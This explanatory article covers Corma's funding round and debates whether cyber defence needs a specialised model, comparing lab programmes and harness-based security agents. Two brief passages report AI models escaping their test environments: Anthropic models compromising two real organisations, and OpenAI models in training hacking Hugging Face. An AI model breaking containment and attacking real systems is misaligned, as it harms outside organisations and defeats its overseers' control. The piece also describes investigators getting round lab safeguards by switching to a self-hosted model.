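# Corma's $125 million funding round and the case for AI models built for cyber defence

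## The funding round and the company

Corma is an Israeli-American company that trains AI models to defend organisations against cyberattack. On 16 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1 billion. It was founded in 2025 and employs 20 to 25 people. Its founder and backers argue that general AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, have become very good at breaking into computer systems but remain poor at protecting them, so defence needs its own model. That claim is open to dispute, and much of the company's value depends on it.

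### The terms

NEA, an American venture capital firm, led the round. Three earlier backers, Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures and Coatue, invested again, according to *Corma Series A* (Dina, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web. The round was a Series A, which normally follows a smaller seed round that funds a company's early work before it has much to sell. Corma had raised $60 million in its seed round, so its total funding is now $185 million.

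The $1 billion valuation is the price of each new share multiplied by the company's total number of shares, and no public market tests it. The Hebrew report in Globes, an Israeli business daily, attributed the figure to Corma. The coverage leaves open whether the $1 billion includes the $125 million raised. If it does, the round's investors together bought 12.5% of the company; if not, they bought about 11%.

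The round was large for Israel, though not a record. Only Sentra, a data security company, raised more that month, with $150 million, according to Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026). Eleven months earlier, 7AI, which sells AI agents for security teams, raised a $130 million Series A that it called the largest in the history of cybersecurity, according to Globes' *Cybersecurity AI agents co 7 AI raises $130m*.

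Corma plans to spend the money on scaling up its models, computing capacity and some selective hiring, but has not published how much will go to each. It needs computing capacity both to train its models and to run them for customers, and the shortage seems to be in running them. Alon Pluda, the chief executive, said that "one of our hardest problems has been securing capacity" for the demand that followed the launch in August. Organisations are on a waiting list, and Corma told them in a blog post that it was working around the clock to add capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Corma Raises $125 Million to Scale AI Cybersecurity* (2026). The company also says that it has increased its server capacity 24-fold, but it gives no starting figure, so its total capacity can't be worked out from this.

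### The founder and a short history

Pluda is a graduate of Psagot, a prestigious programme of the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps. He spent several years as a career officer in technical posts at Unit 8200, the corps' signals intelligence unit, and left the service in 2022. According to Globes, he then co-founded Miggo Security, quarrelled with his co-founders and left. He started Corma in 2025. The company's launch press release (Corma, 2026) calls him "co-founder" and names no other founder. Pluda told Fortune magazine that the company's name is the Elvish word for the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* (Forlini, 2026, *Corma raises $60 million from Sequoia for AI trained to defend*).

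Corma closed its $60 million seed round in early 2026. Sequoia led the round, and Khosla Ventures and Coatue also invested. Corma first deployed a model with customers around the end of June, and publicly announced the company and the seed round on 10 August. It did not disclose a valuation for that round. Forlini reported that the seed money would go into training data, training and recruitment.

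Corma announced its Series A most of a year after closing its seed round, so the timing looks more like an ordinary interval for a fast-growing company than a sudden rush. Most headlines in November put the rounds three months apart, which is the time between the two announcements. Still, Corma had a short commercial record when it announced the $1 billion valuation, as customers had been using its first model for only about 20 weeks.

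In August, Pluda told an interviewer that Corma was working with many leading companies and was in no hurry "to recruit more", in the English of Calcalist's *Corma raises $60 million Seed to build AI*. He almost certainly meant raising more investment, because he was talking about the seed round and the Hebrew verb for recruiting people is also used for raising funds. He has not explained in any detail why he changed his mind. Corma points to demand from large organisations after October, when a run of serious software flaws and breaches became known as Black October. A shortage of computing capacity is expensive to fix and would be reason enough to raise more money.

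Corma has a very small staff for a company valued at $1 billion. In November, Globes counted 20 employees in Tel Aviv and San Francisco, while The Jerusalem Post's *Phenomenal leap* gives a figure of about 25. That works out to $40 million to $50 million of valuation per employee. The team includes former researchers from Google and DeepMind, people from the Israeli language-model company AI21, and veterans of Unit 8200. Corma stresses this mix because few people who can train large models also know how to break into a corporate network.

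### What a customer buys

Corma supplies AI agents rather than a program for security staff to operate. The agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on what they find, and they work inside the security tools that the customer already owns. "We sell virtual human resources," Pluda told Calcalist, and each customer decides how many it wants. In the same interview he insisted that "we are not a product; we provide services" and that the agents replace nobody. He argued that companies already employ thousands of security people and pay heavily for outside services, and that Corma makes the existing staff more effective.

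Throughout its material, Corma compares taking on an agent to hiring a new colleague, and the agent is supposed to learn how the customer's organisation works. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Corma*, the agents fill roles in security operations, identity management (who may log in to what), and cloud and network security. Corma says that Fortune 100 and Fortune 500 companies in healthcare, finance, energy, retail and other sectors use its agents.

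Corma is not the only company with agents of this sort. 7AI reports that its agents handled more than 2.5 million alerts and completed over 650,000 investigations within ten months. Its customers also include Fortune 500 companies. But Aaron Jacobson, a partner at NEA, told The Jerusalem Post that Corma was the only company tackling the problem in a way that scales across organisations. His claim is hard to reconcile with 7AI's figures if he meant agents at work in large companies, and makes more sense if he meant the underlying model.

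### One suspicious login

An invented case shows which part of the work the model does. At 16:50 a payroll clerk at an insurance company signs in from Leeds, where the clerk works. At 17:40 somebody signs in to the same account from a network address in Singapore. The service that checks the company's passwords writes a log entry, a line recording the account, the time, the address, the device and whether the login succeeded. Laptops, mail servers, firewalls and cloud services write log entries too. Security people use the word telemetry for all the records that computers and networks produce about their own activity.

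A large company's machines write far more of these lines than its staff could read, so software collects them and checks them against rules. One common rule compares the locations of successive logins with the time between them. If someone logs in to an account from Leeds and then from Singapore fifty minutes later, the software raises an alert because nobody could travel that far in that time.

The alert goes to the security operations centre, or SOC, the team that watches the organisation's telemetry, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. It may well be a false positive, an alarm raised on harmless activity. For example, the clerk may have switched on a service that routes her traffic through Singapore. An analyst checks whether the account has ever used that address, whether the company has registered the device, and whether the person logging in passed the second check on the clerk's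 phone. Suppose the device is new and, four minutes after the login, the account began forwarding every message with the word "invoice" to an outside address. This is an attack, so the analyst closes the open sessions, resets the password, removes the forwarding and searches for other accounts with logins from the same address. Several of these steps may need separate tools, each with its own way of searching.

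Two measures describe how well a team does this sorting. Say 1,000 alerts come in during a day, and 10 are real attacks. The analysts treat 16 as real, and 8 of the 16 are. Their recall, the share of real attacks that they found, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Their precision, the share of their alarms that were real, is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Treating every alert as an attack would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 1%. Either figure is therefore close to worthless without the other.

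An intruder who logs in through a hijacked computer in Leeds triggers no alert. Finding that person takes threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for signs of an intruder when no alert or question points to one. If two such intruders were in the network on the same day, the team's true recall was 8 out of 12, about 67%, without anyone in the SOC knowing it.

An agent can take over some or all of the analyst's steps. It is built around a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict what text should follow a given stretch of text. Developers produce it in two phases. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to reduce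 the error. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular work. They may train it on worked examples, such as investigations written up by experts, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

A model only turns text into text, so it can't open a log or lock an account by itself. It needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools, memory, instructions and limits. In the payroll case, the harness gives the model the alert and a list of permitted actions. The model outputs a request, such as a search for the account's logins over the past 30 days. The harness runs that search in the customer's own log system and adds the result to the text, and the model uses all the text so far to produce its next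 request. This repeats until the model outputs a verdict and a proposed response. A sensible harness lets the model search freely but requires a person's approval for any action that could do damage, such as locking out the finance department.

Sequoia Capital tells a story that fits this pattern. The head of security at one Corma customer was walking his dog one evening when the agent warned him, through his watch, of a pending attack. He confirmed once, and the agent shut the attacker down. Sequoia is an investor and names neither the man nor his company, so the story is more useful as an illustration of how the product is meant to work than as evidence that it does. In the story, the agent investigates first, and a person then approves the action before the agent takes it. The value of that approval depends on how much a person can judge from a watch screen.

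The model and the harness can improve separately. A security company could put a general model such as Claude or GPT, meant for all kinds of work, into the same harness, with the same tools and limits, and sell agents that look much the same from the outside. Corma is betting on a specialised model, trained mainly for one field. It says its agents continuously learn their surroundings, but has not specified whether this happens in the model or the harness. An agent can "learn" an organisation through notes that the harness stores, without any change to the model's parameters.

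### What Corma has disclosed about its model

In its launch release, Corma described its model as the first foundation model purpose-built for defensive cybersecurity, and said it powers the company's agents and lets them outperform agents built on other models. Pluda went further in Calcalist, saying that training makes Corma's models "much better at cyber than any other model". Neither the release nor the coverage of the November round gives the model's parameter count, a description of its training data or a test score.

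Corma published the headline result of one experiment, in which AI models broke into a network in simulated attacks and then tried to find the intrusion. It named models from OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no result for its own, so the experiment cannot show that Corma's model does better than general models. The company's other published numbers describe customers' response times and coverage, which depend on the harness, the customer's previous habits and the staff as much as on the model.

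Sequoia Capital describes the training as large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated copies of company networks, including their tools, telemetry and background noise. It also promises lower running costs than those of general models, but gives no figures for cost or performance.

The most important gap in the public information is whether Corma pretrained its own model. Globes reported that Corma develops its language models from scratch instead of relying on those of Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Calcalist used the phrase "from the ground up". Taken literally, this means that a company of about 20 people pretrained a model, which is slow and costly. But people in the industry also use such phrases loosely for a company that takes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) and trains it extensively. Corma's release mentions staff with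 experience of both pretraining and post-training, which does not settle the matter. Sequoia's remark that Corma benefits from owning its model's parameters would be roughly as true in either case. The difference matters to an investor because a rival could start from the same open-weight model, whereas a model that Corma had pretrained on security data would be much harder to copy.

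## The case for a model built only for defence

Someone who accepts any of the arguments Corma and its investors make for a specialised model could act on it in three ways. The most expensive is to pretrain a new model with security data in mind. A cheaper option is to train an existing model further, usually an open-weight one. The cheapest is to leave the model as it is and improve the harness around it. Corma develops language models from scratch, according to Globes' *Defensive AI agents co Corma raises $125m at $1b valuation*, and only a need for new pretraining would justify that.

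### Code and telemetry

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker reads a program, thinks of an input that its programmers did not foresee, and writes code to deliver it. The attacker usually knows at once whether the attempt worked. In its launch release, Corma called this work code reasoning "against bounded targets". General models have improved especially fast at coding, partly because public code is plentiful and a computer can automatically check whether a program runs correctly. Any gain in coding also makes a model better at attacking, whether or not its developer intended that.

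Corma describes defence as a search through audit logs, events and network flows (records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much). SiliconANGLE's *Corma launches with $60M in funding for defensive cybersecurity AI* (2026) notes that the signs of an intruder may be weak and weeks apart. For example, an intruder might log in with a payroll clerk's password from a hijacked computer in Leeds. On a Monday the clerk's account opens a folder it has not touched since spring. Nine days later somebody creates a new account for overnight maintenance. Two weeks after that, the maintenance account starts sending somewhat more data than usual to a storage service the company uses. Each event has an ordinary explanation, and they suggest a theft only when an analyst puts them together. If a search finds nothing, the analyst still doesn't know whether the network is clean or the search was poor.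 Sequoia Capital describes defence as open-ended reasoning, in contrast to the goal-directed reasoning of attack.

The division is less clear than that. Social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, takes persuasive language rather than code, and Sequoia itself counts it among the attacks that AI has made cheap. An intruder in an unfamiliar network also has to explore. Analysts often search logs by writing queries, which is a kind of programming. Pluda told Forlini that most defensive work "doesn't have anything to do with coding", which is a fair description of the judgement an analyst exercises, but less so of the searching.

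Sequoia's second argument is that telemetry is "a fundamentally different modality" from ordinary text and barely appears in pretraining data, so general models have not learned defence. "Modality" is too strong, because most log entries are text that a general model can read. Windows, for instance, records a successful login as event 4624, and public manuals and forum posts explain the number. But companies keep their logs private, so a general model has probably seen very little complete telemetry from a large network over several weeks, and even less from a network with a known intruder. It may interpret every line correctly and still be bad at picking out the unusual ones. This is the strongest part of the case, although private logs are hard for Corma to obtain too, which may be why Sequoia describes training in simulated networks.

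Cisco, the American networking company, started from much the same premise in April 2025 but chose a cheaper approach. Yaron Singer, who led the work, argued that security data often comes in "bespoke languages" and changes frequently, according to TechTarget's *Cisco, former Google, Meta experts train cybersecurity LLM*. His group selected the 5 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) most relevant to security from 200 billion tokens of open data, and used them to train Meta's open-weight Llama 3 further. Trend Micro, a security company, had released a model of the same kind a month earlier. The agents that Cisco rolled out that week ran on other models, and it disclosed no test scores at the time, so its example shows that further training was feasible but not how well it worked.

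The data argument therefore supports further training most directly. It would support new pretraining if existing models had a weakness with logs that further training couldn't easily fix. One such weakness may be the way a model splits text into tokens. Developers normally settle this before pretraining, with ordinary prose and code in mind. Long strings such as network addresses and file fingerprints then break into many small pieces, which makes logs slow and costly to process. This may be the best technical reason to train a new model from scratch, but neither Corma's release nor Sequoia's essay makes this argument.

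Some of the missing knowledge can't come from any general training. Whether a login from Singapore is odd depends on whether this insurer has staff there, and the model has to look that up through its harness.

### What Corma counts as defence

In its release, Corma defines defensive cybersecurity as "everything outside of code security". Code security means finding and fixing flaws in software, so the definition leaves out the defensive job general models do best. Corma acknowledges in the same release that GPT, Claude and Gemini can identify and repair bugs, and Pluda told Globes that general models are excellent at identifying vulnerabilities, which is why attackers use them so efficiently.

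But a newly found flaw is useful to both sides until somebody fixes it. Suppose 5,000 companies run the same file-sharing program, and a model finds a flaw in it. An attacker who learns of the flaw can try it on all 5,000. If the program's maker finds it first and issues a fix, every company that installs the fix is safe from that attack, and its analysts don't have to search the logs for an intruder who got in that way.

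Much of Corma's public case depends on leaving out software repair. In November the company wrote that AI's offensive capabilities had been growing exponentially while its defensive capabilities were "barely moving", PYMNTS reported. That may be true of searching telemetry, but it can't be true of defence in the ordinary sense, because that includes repairing software, and models have become much better at it over the same period.

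Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security and now co-founder of a security company, takes nearly the opposite view in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*. He holds that AI has so far favoured defenders, and the examples include the mass fixing of bugs and "superhuman network monitoring". Network monitoring falls within Corma's own definition, so Saxe and Corma disagree about more than terminology.

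The definition has a practical basis, because a hospital can't rewrite its suppliers' software. It has to wait for a fix, install it, and meanwhile notice anyone who has already got in. Even perfect code would not have kept out the intruder who had the payroll clerk's password. Corma's definition reasonably describes what a hospital or an insurer needs to buy. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI as a whole has tipped the balance towards attackers. Corma's points about rare events, long runs of decisions and running costs are equally strong under either definition.

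### Rare events

Pluda often compares defence to finding a needle in a haystack. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 log records are malicious, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises an alarm on 90 of the 100 malicious records, but also on 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive 1,089 alarms, of which only 90, about 8%, are real.

The detector is reasonably accurate, but harmless records outnumber malicious ones by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless records produces far more false alarms than there are alarms from real attacks. The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

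| Case | Malicious records found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The 100 malicious records lie among 10 million | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| A second, independent check of every alarm, with the original error rates | 81 | 10 | 89% |

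Perfect recall hardly improves the share of alarms that are real, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate greatly increases it. Specialised training might achieve that cut by giving the model more experience of ordinary activity, which a developer could provide by training an existing model further on labelled telemetry. But the last row shows that a second check can raise the share even more, though it loses 9 of the 90 real finds. That check has to draw on different evidence, such as the company's list of registered devices, because a model that rereads the same record will probably repeat its mistake.

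Rare events therefore justify better tools at least as much as training, and they do not particularly support new pretraining. The same arithmetic applies to any model Corma builds. Models also often have only part of the record because, as Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*, many companies discard their logs after a fairly short time to save on storage. Training cannot recover those logs. If the payroll company keeps its logs for 14 days, the record of the clerk's unusual visit to the folder is deleted before the maintenance account starts sending out data.

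### Thousands of decisions

Corma also argues that a defender has to stay consistent through thousands of decisions in a row. Small error rates add up over runs of that length, so an agent that looks almost perfect on single decisions can still be unreliable over a full day's work. If an agent makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, and each decision is independent, its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right is only 37%. At 99% accuracy the chance would be about 1 in 23,000, and at 99.99% it would be 90%.

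An attacker can make far more mistakes than a defender and still succeed. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, an opinion piece, describes how an attacking agent can take thousands of actions to learn which paths fail and keep working on the others. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same model could therefore easily be good enough for attack but not for defence, even if it were equally accurate at both.

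The calculation makes defence look harder than it is. Many wrong decisions do no harm, and an agent can often correct an earlier mistake. An intruder also has to take several steps after getting in, and each may leave a trace. If a defender has a 20% chance of spotting each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, it will spot at least one 89% of the time. That counts against Sequoia's statement that, with models of equal quality, attackers "will always have an advantage". Having many chances to detect an intruder helps less when the intruder plants a single backdoor and then waits.

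Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands how one tool reports times will misread the times in every result from that tool. Errors therefore cluster, so more days pass without any than if they were independent, and some days have many.

Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would increase the 37% to 90%. A developer might do this by training an existing model further on long investigations and rewarding it for finishing them correctly. A harness that caught nine of every ten mistakes before they took effect would achieve the same result in this example. The argument for consistency is good, but it doesn't justify new pretraining.

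### Whether the large labs will do the work

Developers of general models could give them more practice at defence, but Sequoia Capital doubts that they will. It argues that labs racing towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, won't take "the detour" of overhauling their training for defence, and that nobody should bet their security on the labs doing so. This forecast about business priorities is plausible, because a lab that used the same researchers and computers to improve coding would have far more customers for the result.

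The forecast assumes, though, that a model for defence needs an overhaul of training. If a lab could get most of the benefit by adding simulated company networks to its existing post-training, it would need little extra work. A rival security company could also do this with an open-weight model, without waiting for the labs. If defence requires new pretraining, the labs' reluctance is easier to believe, but the job is much harder for a company as small as Corma. So the argument supports having somebody specialise in defence, but doesn't show how they should train their model.

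Sequoia also makes a more ambitious argument based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. If each larger general model gains more at attack than at defence, the gap widens with every release, and a company that waits for the next model ends up worse off. A model trained for defence might gain more from the same computing power. If so, this would be a strong reason for specialised training, whether in pretraining or afterwards. Showing this would require scores for several generations of models on the same tasks. Sequoia offers only Corma's experiment with simulated attacks, which shows a gap at just one point in time.

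Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, said in the launch release that as attacks become more autonomous, they threaten hospitals and critical infrastructure as well as data and money, so defence needs "entirely new approaches". Autonomous attacks had already happened by then. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 had escaped their test environments and compromised two real organisations after a configuration error left those environments connected to the internet, SiliconANGLE reported. High stakes are a good reason to spend more on defence, but not to prefer a new approach to one that already works, and the people running a hospital might well prefer the proven one.

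Pluda goes further in the same release, saying that neither human teams, better tools nor general AI can match the speed and sophistication of AI attackers. This is easy to believe of people working by hand but much harder to believe of general models, because an attacker and a defender who both use Claude have the same model at the same speed. The Next Web's *Corma raised $60M from Sequoia to build the defensive AI* (2026) makes the more modest argument that defenders need to be autonomous because attackers already are. That argument supports using agents, whichever model they run on.

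### A smaller model of one's own

Sequoia also argues that a defensive agent has to process telemetry around the clock, even when nothing is happening, while an attacker pays for computing only during an attack. It says that Corma's model costs much less per token than general models. That is plausible if Corma's model is smaller, since smaller models generally need fewer calculations per token. A model for one field can be smaller because it doesn't need as much general knowledge.

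A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap investigation, because a model at a fifth of the price saves nothing if it needs five times as many tokens. A cheap model also doesn't have to be pretrained from scratch. Cisco built its model from Llama 3, and TechTarget reports that it could run on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A harness can also cut costs by using simple rules to discard most records and calling the model only for the rest, but if an intruder's records look ordinary, they would never reach the model.

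Speed matters because an intruder may need only minutes to do serious damage. Corma says its models can make some breach-response work 100 times faster, according to Deutscher, who gives no baseline. It also says one of them outperformed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on DefenseBench V5, a test of how reliably and quickly a model completes defensive tasks. Deutscher's article includes no scores, so readers can't tell how large the lead was or how much reliability and speed each contributed to it. A faster model shortens only the part of a response that it carries out. If the model takes 20 seconds to reach a verdict and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve the action, doubling the model's speed saves 10 seconds.

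The argument for owning the model has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from an incident unrelated to Corma. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models that were still in training broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate using general models hosted by the large labs. According to SC Media, the labs' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting real attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Other investigators could easily have the same problem, because evidence from a real break-in is full of malware and stolen passwords.

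Hugging Face got round the restrictions with an existing general model, without any new pretraining. Its experience supports using a model that the defender controls, which an organisation with the right staff can download. It is unclear whether Corma's customers get that control. Sequoia argues that Corma is free from the labs' rules because it owns its model's parameters. But the waiting list and the shortage of server capacity suggest that Corma runs the model itself for most customers. Those customers would still depend on an outside supplier, though one with a strong commercial reason to let them examine malware.

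## The case for general models and better software around them

Two groups of companies think defenders can do without a new foundation model, though both, like Corma, sell what they recommend. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that general models, sometimes with a little extra training, are already useful for most defensive work, and that the urgent job is to get the strongest ones to trustworthy defenders. Security companies such as Simbian argue that general models do badly at defence on their own but well with the right software around them.

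### The labs' argument

OpenAI says on *Daybreak*, its security programme page, that a capable model can now use thousands of reasoning steps to work through security tasks that once required specialist tools and many handoffs between people. If so, an investigator's main skill is general reasoning. Working out why a payroll account opened an unfamiliar folder is much like working out why a program crashes, so a model that gets better at one should get better at the other.

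The labs also make an argument about timing. OpenAI's head of national security policy said in April that attackers don't need the most advanced models to do real harm, because mid-tier ones already help them (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). On this view, restricting the best models to a few approved partners hurts defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

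General models normally come with safeguards that screen security requests, and these block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes the safeguards after checking who a defender is and what the work involves. The programme now has two tiers, which OpenAI introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models for incident response, malware analysis, code review and similar work, and OpenAI recommends it to most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models with extra cybersecurity training for people authorised to test a system by attacking it.

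OpenAI has replaced those specialised models quickly. It announced GPT-5.4 Cyber on 14 April, according to Scott's *Why Anthropic's closed approach may be safer than OpenAI's*. OpenAI's announcement *Daybreak* (2026) explains that the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly meant to refuse fewer requests, and that the full version in June was also more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Cyber.

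OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber by lightly adapting a finished general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the approach the labs favour. Whenever the general model improves, the next cyber variant can build on it, while a company that pretrains its own model has to pay for that improvement itself. The extra cyber training doesn't always help, as the general model beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on one of OpenAI's own tests of finding and reporting flaws.

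Anthropic was more cautious about access. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. It added about 150 more in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but kept the model off general sale because it thought no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By August it was ready to widen access further. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from letting users prompt the model directly, so it is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. A hospital, for example, would receive a patch or an alert without prompting the model itself.

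OpenAI has a similar scheme that lets companies including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco build its models into their products without passing on direct access, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders such as water utilities and community banks, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is eight times the size of Corma's round, although much of it is discounted use of OpenAI's models rather than cash.

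### What the labs have trained for

The labs clearly haven't ignored defenders. On 10 August, the day Corma announced itself, OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers and expanded its partner scheme. Sequoia Capital predicted that the labs would not take the "detour" of overhauling their training for defence, but whether they have changed it depends on the kind of defence.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws in code and combine them into working attacks, and its published tests of the model cover that sort of work. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The work cycle OpenAI describes for Daybreak includes listing an organisation's systems, finding and confirming flaws, and assigning and checking repairs, but it has no stage for finding an intruder who is already inside.

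The labs report much less about telemetry. Anthropic's first Glasswing update gives one example outside code: Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI lists investigating suspicious activity among the uses of Daybreak, but the results it gives from Europe are software flaws. For example, the EU's cybersecurity agency found four with the models' help, and Poland's national response team found six in one company's router software.

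The labs' models still do a good deal of telemetry work. OpenAI uses AI to sort almost all of its own security alerts before an analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), though this doesn't show how well the AI sorts them. Abnormal, one of OpenAI's partners, uses the GPT cyber models to investigate odd behaviour by user accounts and AI agents, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. Anthropic's partners sell alert-sorting products that run on Claude Opus. Neither lab has announced special training on logs for these uses, though either could do it without an announcement.

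So Sequoia's prediction has proved wrong for code but, as far as outsiders can tell, right for telemetry. The labs could reply that they don't need to overhaul their training because general ability is enough.

Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, gives a good reason to doubt that reply in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026). Developers can train a model on thousands of attacks because a computer can easily check each one, but defence has no equally easy test. Montenegro expects more capable models to widen the gap between attack and defence about as often as they narrow it.

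He expects defenders to respond by relying more on measures whose success they can check. These include faster patching, dividing a network into sealed-off parts, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device. A passkey might have stopped the intruder who had the payroll clerk's password. This shift suits the labs better than it suits Corma, because the labs emphasise code.

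### How Anthropic sorts its own alerts

The most detailed account of a lab using its general models on telemetry comes from Anthropic, whose security team built a platform called CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence). When an alert arrives, Claude searches internal documents, code, databases and Slack messages for relevant facts. It then labels the alert, for instance as malicious or a false positive, and adds a confidence score. Analysts can also ask questions in plain English, which Claude turns into database queries. An investigation takes three to four minutes and typically involves 25 tool calls.

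About one in three alerts was a false positive before CLUE, compared with 7% now. In 30 days the system made about 27,000 tool calls, enough for a little over 1,000 investigations at 25 calls per investigation. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken people 1,870 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters per investigation.

These are good results for ordinary Claude models, but they are weak evidence of recall, the share of real attacks that CLUE catches. If CLUE dismissed a real attack as harmless, the false-positive figure would barely change. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed, and that it is still working out how often Claude catches things analysts miss and how often analysts catch things Claude misses. When Anthropic published the account in May, CLUE only responded to alerts and questions. Having Claude search the logs unprompted was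 an idea for later. That would require finding rare signs of an attack in a large volume of data, which Corma says general models are too weak to do.

Jackie Bow, the team's technical lead, gives much of the credit to context from inside the company. For example, a Slack message about planned maintenance can explain a strange configuration change. Claude can read that message only because the harness gives it access to Slack, so Anthropic's experience supports Simbian's view as well as its own.

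### What a harness adds

In April Simbian gave 11 general models real attack data to investigate, with very little software around them, and none passed. Its chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, concluded that models need "outside intelligence in the form of a sophisticated harness" (Williams, 2026, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*). Kumar agrees with Corma that defence is harder than attack and that general models struggle with it, but he disagrees about the remedy.

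Suppose an agent in the payroll case has to find out whether the Singapore login was an attack. If the model tackles the whole question at once, it may run one enormous search, lose track of what it found and settle on the first plausible explanation. A harness can split the work into the steps an analyst would take, from identifying the device to checking other accounts, and require an answer to each before it gives the model the next.

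The harness can also limit queries, which saves money. A search for every login in the past month might return 40 million lines, far more than the model can read. The harness can require an account name and a time range, and return a count before any records.

A long investigation may still produce more text than the model can process at once, so the harness stores each result outside the model, together with the query that produced it. If the model found at step 2 that the device was new, it can retrieve that result at step 40.

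Finally, the harness can check the model's claims. If the model concludes that the device was new, the harness can require it to name the record that shows this, and then run the search again. It can also have a second model argue that the login was innocent. These checks catch evidence that the model invented or misread, but not suspicious activity that it overlooked. If the model doesn't flag a new account for overnight maintenance, the harness has no claim to check. The harness could force the model to examine every new account, but only if somebody thought of that rule beforehand.

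Builders of these systems differ on how much to prescribe. Bow's team found that Claude, given a goal, some tools and firm limits, often took useful routes that a fixed procedure would have excluded. According to Anthropic, engineers at Vega, a security company that also builds on Claude, write instructions for triaging and investigating each kind of detection, and Vega's agents apply them to every alert. A fixed procedure is more consistent and easier to audit. But if the best harness lets the model choose its strategy, the choice of model matters more than Simbian's view implies.

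Simbian's own test is also evidence against the strongest form of that view, that the harness determines the result regardless of the model. Every model ran in the same simple loop, yet Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as much as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A better harness might narrow or widen that difference, but finding out would require running the same models again in a good one.

### Simbian's 95%

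Kumar also said that Simbian had reached 95% accuracy in customers' live environments by using some of these techniques. The figure is the company's own, and its most serious weakness is that he didn't define accuracy. He also didn't name the customers or models, give the number of investigations, or explain how Simbian decided which answers were right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 10 were real attacks. An agent that called every alert harmless would be right 990 times, with 99% accuracy and zero recall. An agent with 95% accuracy could therefore be excellent or useless. It would also be a mistake to credit the harness with the difference between the 95% production figure and the models' failure in Simbian's test, which asked them to find evidence of attacks in telemetry. The production figure may come from judging alerts that other software had already raised, which is an easier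 job.

eSentire, which detects and responds to attacks on its customers' behalf, reports the same percentage with more behind it. Its Claude-based system matched the company's top analysts in 95% of 1,000 investigations, according to Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*. If the 1,000 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that. But agreement with analysts is a limited standard, because an attack that both they and Claude missed would count as a success.

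### The Canadian trial

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is a government body that defends networks and does not sell models or the software around them. It tested whether general models could write detection rules, like the one that compares logins from Leeds and Singapore. Analysts typically take several hours to a week to develop and test such rules. An automated system did the work in under an hour, according to the centre's publication *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence*.

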